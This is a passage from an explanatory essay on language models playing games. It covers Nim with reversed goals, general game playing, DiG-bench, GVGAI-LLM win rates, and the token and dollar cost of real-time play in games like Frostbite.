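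Suppose there are six items left and each player can take one, two or three. These are the results if both players then play perfectly:

| Move | Items left | Normal version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 1 | 5 | Lose | Win |
| Take 2 | 4 | Win | Lose |
| Take 3 | 3 | Lose | Lose |

As in the earlier game with two decisions, choosing a move that used to lose isn't enough, because taking three loses in both versions. Nim is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can replan. However, the paper treats the normal and reversed versions as separate games and used models from the time of GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about whether a current model that had mastered one version could switch to the other.

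There is better evidence that language models can predict the effects of moves without tying those predictions to a goal. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them what would follow from given moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the next situation without error in over 95% of cases. The models made more mistakes when predicting several moves ahead.

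In one of the public DiG-bench games, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of a sequence of goals. GPT-6 Astra won this game with Schema, as it did the other 20. But the reversal is one of the game's rules, and the player's overall goal, to win, stays the same.

A leading model that understood a simple turn-based game would probably stop scoring if told to score as little as possible, but this isn't certain. Lampinen and McClelland's small network received a correct description of the reversed goal and still collected the wrong color. Current language models have had far more practice with instructions, but a long record of successful play in the context could still lead a model to repeat its old plans. Reaching an exact score or touching everything once would be harder, because these goals also require accurate counting over many moves.

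### Fast games and what they cost

All of these games let the player stop to think, whereas in Frostbite the ice floes keep drifting. ARC-AGI-3's designers made it turn-based to test reasoning and not reflexes. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed and Slay the Spire, but those games let the player stop to think too.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on six arcade-style games, some with enemies that move on their own. The models received the rules in words and the screen as text characters. The table compares the win rates of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the nine overall, with those of two reinforcement learning agents and a program that plans by simulating the game.

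| Game | Gemini 3 Flash | DQN | PPO | Planning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80% | 56% | 64% | 100% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Escape | 96% | 16% | 12% | 68% |
| Sokoban, computer-made levels | 68% | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Sokoban, human-made levels | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zelda | 76% | 0% | 8% | 76% |

Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as both learning agents in every game, without any training on these games and with no record of its earlier moves. Much stronger models have appeared since. But none of the nine language models beat Boulderdash, which combines fast enemies with falling rocks and large levels. Speed also mattered less in this test than it would in an arcade, because the game moved forward one step each time the model replied.

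Models that reason before they answer used about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. An Atari agent usually makes 15 decisions a second, or 4,500 in a five-minute session of Frostbite. At 8,000 tokens per decision, a model would have to process 36 million tokens in that session, or 120,000 a second, to keep up. Fewer decisions and shorter prompts would reduce these figures a great deal, but the game character would still drown if the model thought for several seconds about each jump.

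Even turn-based play is expensive. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 55 private games in a run that cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Keeping the model's reasoning in the 99.9% run raised its score and lowered the cost, compared with $26,098 to $49,791 for its standard runs.

However, a language model doesn't have to choose every move. With Schema, the system carries out a plan without calling the model again until a prediction fails. Similarly, a model could write a fast program to play Frostbite and change the program's target when someone asks for fish instead of points. The program would have to recognize moving objects on the screen and predict where the floes and animals will be when Bailey lands. If those predictions kept failing, the system would have to stop and wait for the model while Bailey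 was in the middle of the river.
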